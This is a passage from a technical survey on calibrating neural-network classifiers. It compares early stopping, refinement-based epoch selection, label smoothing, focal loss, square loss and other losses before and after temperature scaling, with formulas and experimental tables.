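The angle between the early-stopped and penalised weight vectors is therefore at most 45 degrees, and the early-stopped vector is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalised one. In the model with one example and one weight, gradient descent reaches a margin of 4.57 and a confidence of 99.0% after 100 units of time. The matching penalty of 0.01 gives a margin of 3.36 and a confidence of 96.6%, so the early-stopped weight is 1.36 times the penalised one.

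A threefold difference in length changes confidence a lot, so the correspondence is only a rough guide. For separable data, the two paths also converge in direction. If the support vectors span all the training inputs, then for suitably matched penalties the distance between the paths shrinks to zero, even as both grow without limit. Wu and colleagues give an example with only two training points where this condition fails and the distance grows without limit, though extremely slowly. These results don't apply to AdamW, whose weight decay lets confidence settle much closer to one.

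### Splitting the loss into two errors

Validation loss is the usual guide for choosing when to stop, but it adds up two errors of which only one is hard to repair. Let $f(X)$ be the list of probabilities that a model gives for input $X$, and let $C$ be the actual class frequencies among all inputs that receive the same list. For cross-entropy,

$$\text{loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(C \,\|\, f(X))\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(C)\big]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

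where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $H(C) = -\sum_k C_k \ln C_k$ is the entropy. The refinement error is low if the model's outputs separate inputs with different labels, whatever probabilities it attaches to them.

The earlier two-class model gets 490 of 500 easy images and 365 of 500 hard ones right. With its logits at twice their well-calibrated size, its loss is 0.414. The entropies of the two accuracies, 0.98 and 0.73, average 0.341, which is the refinement error. The remaining 0.073 is calibration error, which a temperature of about 2 removes. With the logits at five times their well-calibrated size, the loss is 0.878, but the refinement error is still 0.341.

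Weather forecasters and statisticians have for decades split the expected loss into calibration error and refinement error. Berta and colleagues proved, for any proper loss and any number of classes, that the refinement error is the loss left after the best recalibration, so one can estimate it by recalibrating the model and measuring the loss that remains.

Calibration error and refinement error generally reach their minimums at different times during training. Suppose the calibration error is 0.02 and the refinement error 0.30 at epoch 60, and they are 0.10 and 0.25 at epoch 150. Validation loss is 0.32 at epoch 60 and 0.35 at epoch 150, so ordinary early stopping keeps the earlier model. After recalibration, however, the earlier model has a loss of 0.30 and the later one 0.25.

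### Stopping on the rescaled loss

Berta and colleagues therefore fit a temperature on the validation set after every epoch and record the validation loss after rescaling. They keep the model from the epoch where this loss is lowest and apply that epoch's temperature to it. They credit Rishabh Ranjan and colleagues, who found in 2024 that selecting epochs this way improved image classifiers and instruction-tuned language models, but did not link the gain to refinement error.

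The procedure fits a temperature hundreds of times, so each fit has to be fast. Cross-entropy is a convex function of $1/T$, so 30 steps of bisection on its slope locate the minimum. The procedure fits and evaluates the temperature on the same validation data, which worked as well as cross-validation in the experiments, presumably because a single number can hardly overfit. If the model gets every validation example right, the best temperature is zero, which gives every prediction 100% confidence. To guard against this, Berta and colleagues mix a small share of the uniform distribution, $1/(n+1)$ for $n$ validation examples, into every prediction. With 5,000 validation images and ten classes, no confidence can then exceed 99.98%.

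They tested the method on a ResNet-18 and a wide ResNet, trained ten times on each of three image datasets for 300 epochs with augmentation and mild weight decay. The table shows the average test loss after temperature scaling:

| Network and dataset | Stopped on validation loss | Stopped on accuracy | Stopped on rescaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
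| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| Wide ResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

Stopping on the rescaled loss lowered the test loss by 2% to 4% on the two CIFAR datasets and by 1% or less on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 the ResNet-18's accuracy also rose from 94.6% to 95.1%, because ordinary early stopping had ended training too soon. On CIFAR-100 accuracy didn't improve, so the lower loss came entirely from better probabilities. Only the CIFAR-100 gains were clearly larger than the variation between runs.

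Berta and colleagues found the same pattern on tables of mixed numerical and categorical data, where they tested two perceptrons and XGBoost, which adds up many decision trees. Stopping on the rescaled loss helped on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples. Stopping on accuracy often gave a poor loss even after temperature scaling. Results on smaller datasets were noisy, and the benefit became visible at about 10,000 examples, of which 1,600 were validation data.

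A simple model shows why nothing forces the two minimums to coincide. Suppose that the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution, with the same covariance $\Sigma$ for both classes and opposite means. Let $w$ be the weights of a linear classifier, $w_*$ the best possible ones, and $\|w\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$ the standard deviation of the logits within a class. Berta and colleagues show that the error rate and the refinement error depend only on

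$$a_w = \frac{w^\top \Sigma\, w_*}{\|w\|_\Sigma}$$

which measures how well the direction of the weights matches the best one. Calibration error is zero exactly when $\|w\|_\Sigma = a_w$. A classifier with $a_w = 2.56$ has an error rate of 10%. If its logits have a standard deviation of 5.12, it is overconfident, and a temperature of 2 repairs it completely.

For regularised logistic regression on such data, they calculated that choosing the penalty to minimise refinement error and then rescaling lowered the test loss by 2% in one typical case and by up to 25% in others. When most features are about equally informative, the calibration error usually reaches its minimum before the refinement error, as it does in image classification. The order is usually reversed when a few informative features are mixed with many useless ones.

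In this model, a single temperature removes all of the calibration error. That isn't guaranteed for real networks, and temperature scaling fails badly when many classes overlap. When some calibration error remains, the loss after temperature scaling overestimates the refinement error. Small validation sets also make this estimate noisy.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing gives cross-entropy a minimum at finite logits by changing the labels. With $K$ classes and a strength $\varepsilon$, the correct class gets the target $1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/K$ instead of 1, and every other class gets $\varepsilon/K$ instead of 0. Cross-entropy is lowest when the probabilities equal the targets. Since the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, the best gap between the correct logit and each of the others is

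$$\ln\frac{1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/K}{\varepsilon/K} = \ln\left(1 + \frac{K(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01, so the gap is ln 91, or about 4.5.

| Classes | $\varepsilon$ | Confidence at the minimum | Logit gap at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.991 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.910 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.901 | 6.8 |
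| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.900 | 9.1 |

Larger logits now raise the loss. In the second row, the loss on an example rises from 0.50 at the best gap to 0.90 at a gap of 10. A network with enough parameters can still interpolate, but further training no longer makes it more confident.

The limit on confidence depends only on $\varepsilon$ and the number of classes, not on the network's accuracy. If a network's confidence is still about 0.91 on new images, it is overconfident at a test accuracy of 75% and underconfident at 95%. The smoothed loss also isn't proper. If an event in a two-class problem has a true probability of 0.7, smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ leads even a perfect learner with unlimited data to predict 0.68.

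### Focal loss and margin penalties

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes sure of the right answer:

$$\ell = -(1 - p)^\gamma \ln p$$

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class and $\gamma$ is a positive number, often 3. It was designed for object detection, where the many easy examples outweigh the hard ones. With $\gamma = 3$, an example at $p = 0.9$ contributes a thousandth of its cross-entropy to the loss.

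Unlike label smoothing, focal loss has no minimum at finite logits, but it greatly slows the growth of confidence. When $p$ is close to 1, the loss is about $(1-p)^{\gamma+1}$. In the two-class model with one training example, its slope at a large margin $m$ is therefore about $(\gamma+1)\,e^{-(\gamma+1)m}$, and the margin grows like $\ln t/(\gamma+1)$. With $\gamma = 3$, each additional nine of confidence takes 10,000 times as long as the one before, compared with ten times for cross-entropy, and reaching 99% takes about six million units of time, compared with 103.

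Focal loss is also further from proper than label smoothing. If the true probability is 0.7, the focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ is lowest on average at a prediction of about 0.56. A network that learned the true probabilities well would therefore give underconfident predictions. In an interpolating network, this bias counteracts the overconfidence that comes from fitting each label exactly, and with a suitable $\gamma$ the two roughly cancel.

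Liu, Rony and colleagues (2022), in *Class Adaptive Network Calibration*, summarise earlier work that treats these methods as variations on one constraint. Label smoothing, focal loss and an explicit reward for spread-out predictions all pull the gaps between the largest logit and the others towards zero. Gaps of exactly zero would make all classes equally likely, so the constraint is useful only because training never fully meets it. An improved version penalises only the part of each gap that exceeds a chosen margin $m$:

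$$\ell_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{j} \max\big(0,\ \max_k z_k - z_j - m\big)$$

where $\ell_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy. With ten classes and $m = 6$, confidence can rise freely to 97.8%. At that point cross-entropy pulls on each gap with a force of only 0.0024, so even a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ stops it from widening further.

A single $\lambda$ sets the same penalty strength for rare and common classes. Liu and colleagues give each class its own strength and adjust it during training based on the network's performance on validation data. Of the methods they compared, this one had the best accuracy and calibration on ImageNet. On a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, it had the best calibration and the second-best accuracy.

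### Square loss

Squared error has finite targets, so the outputs don't have to keep growing, but applying the softmax to them gives badly underconfident probabilities. Hu, Wang and colleagues instead read the probabilities directly from the outputs in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers* (2022). With labels of +1 and −1, the output that minimises the expected squared error is $2\eta - 1$, where $\eta$ is the true probability of the label +1, so an output $f$ gives the estimate $(f+1)/2$ for $\eta$.

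With more classes, they use $K$ target vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$ of length 1 that point as far apart as possible, and estimate the probability of class $k$ as

$$\frac{(K-1)\, f \cdot v_k + 1}{K}$$

If the output of a ten-class network lies halfway between zero and the target for "cat", the estimated probability is 0.55 for "cat" and 0.05 for each of the other nine classes. The estimates always sum to one, but individual values can fall below 0 or above 1.

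Hu and colleagues prove that the largest error of $(f+1)/2$ as an estimate of the true probability, over all inputs, shrinks to zero as the number of examples $n$ grows. The theorem covers very wide networks with one hidden layer whose training stays in the nearly linear regime, on inputs of fixed dimension $d$ and length 1. It assumes that the true probability changes smoothly with the input and that training includes a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because a network that fitted noisy labels exactly would output +1 or −1 at every training example, making the estimate 1 or 0.

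The guarantee is weak for inputs with a realistic number of variables. The error bound shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(4d-2)}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the number of input variables. With only ten variables, halving the bound takes about 270 billion times as much data.

According to Hu and colleagues, cross-entropy has no such guarantee, because a network with limited logits cannot represent probabilities very close to 0 or 1. This seems a minor obstacle in practice, since a logit of 5 already gives a probability of 99.3%. Wu and colleagues also prove that early-stopped logistic regression recovers the true probabilities on average, though not necessarily at every input.

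The experiments are better evidence for the square loss. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had a test ECE of 0.0097 with the square loss and 0.028 with cross-entropy, at about 95% accuracy in both cases. On CIFAR-100, the square loss reduced overconfidence without removing it. A ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.068 with the square loss and 0.094 with cross-entropy, but its accuracy was 78.9% instead of 79.8%. Wide ResNets were over a percentage point more accurate with the square loss on both datasets.

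### Margins that hold up near the training images

Morosini and colleagues designed their loss to prevent margins that are large at a training image but collapse when the image changes slightly. The objective, which they call CalMO, adds two penalties to cross-entropy:

$$\ell_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_r\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \lambda_s\, \|\nabla_x\, m(x, y)\|^2$$

Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is an altered copy of the image, found by a short search for the change of at most 8/255 per pixel that raises the loss most. The first penalty, with strength $\lambda_r = 0.5$, penalises differences between the predictions on the two versions. The second, with strength $\lambda_s = 0.01$, limits how fast the margin $m$ changes with the image.

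It is less clear than the motivation suggests whether this should help on test images. Two photographs of cats usually differ by far more than 8/255 per pixel, so a margin that holds under such small changes may not hold from one photograph to another.

They repeated their ResNet-20 experiment on CIFAR-10 with other losses. The table shows the test ECE at the best validation step:

| Optimiser | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss | CalMO |
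|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.081 | 0.082 | 0.029 | 0.056 |
| AdamW | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.042 | 0.045 |
| Muon | 0.065 | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| SAM | 0.020 | 0.067 | 0.089 | 0.017 |

CalMO lowered the ECE with every optimiser and never reduced accuracy. With SGD, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.1%. Focal loss gave a lower ECE than CalMO with SGD and AdamW, but the difference with AdamW was much smaller than the variation between runs. Networks trained with SAM were already well calibrated, and label smoothing and focal loss made their calibration much worse, as one would expect from methods that limit confidence regardless of accuracy.

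The best choice of penalties depended on the optimiser. With AdamW, the first penalty alone gave a lower ECE than both together (0.039), and with SGD and SAM, the second alone did slightly better than both. Only Muon needed both, as each penalty alone left its ECE at about 0.05. The first penalty adds a three-step search to every training step. Morosini and colleagues present the objective as a targeted intervention that isn't always the best choice.

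### Comparing losses after temperature scaling

All these comparisons are between raw outputs, before any recalibration. Wang, Feng and Zhang, in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), tested what remains of the advantage when every network gets a temperature fitted on held-out data. They trained ResNet-32 networks on three image datasets and a smaller convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online forum posts in 20 categories. The table shows their average test ECE in percent over five runs:

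| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss | Cross-entropy, rescaled | Label smoothing, rescaled | Focal loss, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03 | 1.84 | 1.01 | 0.72 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 | 2.72 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 2.54 | 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 | 2.27 | 2.34 | 1.35 | 1.37 | 2.14 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 | 5.85 | 3.82 | 3.11 | 5.22 | 3.77 |

Without rescaling, ordinary cross-entropy was the worst choice on every dataset. With rescaling, it had the lowest ECE of the three losses on every dataset, although on CIFAR-100 its lead over label smoothing was far smaller than the variation between runs. A fourth method, which penalises the absolute size of the logits, beat cross-entropy only on 20 Newsgroups, with an ECE of 2.71%. Cross-entropy also did best when Wang and colleagues replaced temperature scaling with histogram binning, which replaces each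 prediction's confidence with the accuracy of its confidence bin on held-out data.

Focal loss also reduced accuracy, from 64.6% to 60.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 72.9% to 59.2% on 20 Newsgroups. Label smoothing did not reduce accuracy by as much as one percentage point on any dataset.

The fitted temperatures explain part of the pattern. For cross-entropy they ranged from 1.8 to 4.2, so the networks were strongly overconfident and rescaling could correct a lot. With label smoothing they were all between 0.96 and 1.11, so the average confidence was already about right and a single temperature couldn't fix the remaining error. On CIFAR-10, the reliability diagrams show that the regularised networks were still overconfident on their least certain predictions, with or without rescaling.

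Wang and colleagues suggest that these losses erase the difference between easy and hard examples. To test this, they measured the difficulty of each training image by the epoch from which the network always classified it correctly. Under cross-entropy, the largest logits varied widely between images and partly reflected when the network had learned each one. Under label smoothing, they fell in a narrow range, and images learned early were hard to tell from those learned late. This fits the fact that label smoothing pulls every training example towards the same logit gap, whereas cross-entropy lets an image that the network fits early keep a larger gap.

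The loss of information also showed up during training. Wang and colleagues computed the ECE at each epoch with the best temperature for the test data. With label smoothing, this ECE began to rise markedly at about the tenth epoch on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and it rose earlier and further with stronger smoothing.

The experiment favours cross-entropy because Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its ECE on the test data before rescaling, and the best strength for a network that will be rescaled is probably lower. Their results therefore show that a loss tuned to give good raw probabilities can be a poor starting point for temperature scaling, but not that every amount of smoothing is harmful. Comparing test losses after rescaling would better show how much information the outputs retain, because ECE doesn't measure refinement error.

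Wang and colleagues also tried a loss that makes overconfidence worse, $-(1+p)^{\gamma} \ln p$, which gives more weight to examples the network is already sure about. Its raw ECE was higher than that of cross-entropy in most cases. After temperature scaling, its ECE was lower than that of cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but not on SVHN, and a mild focal loss did best on 20 Newsgroups. No loss was best on all four datasets.

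Liu and colleagues, who favour changing the loss, object that temperature scaling is sensitive to the particular network and validation set and works poorly when the data change after training. Wang and colleagues obtained a low ECE with small validation sets, which makes the first objection doubtful for ordinary test sets. They did not test changes in the data, so the second objection remains a reason to want good probabilities before any rescaling.

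Berta and colleagues agree with Wang and colleagues, citing the 2021 result as evidence that changing the training loss improves calibration before recalibration but not after it. They also turned off label smoothing in the default settings of one of their perceptrons because it makes the loss improper. Morosini and colleagues aimed to improve calibration without any correction after training, and they compared only raw outputs. Their networks trained with Muon would be a good test case, because CalMO reduced the ECE of those networks by more than two thirds, and a single fitted temperature might have done the same with very little computation.
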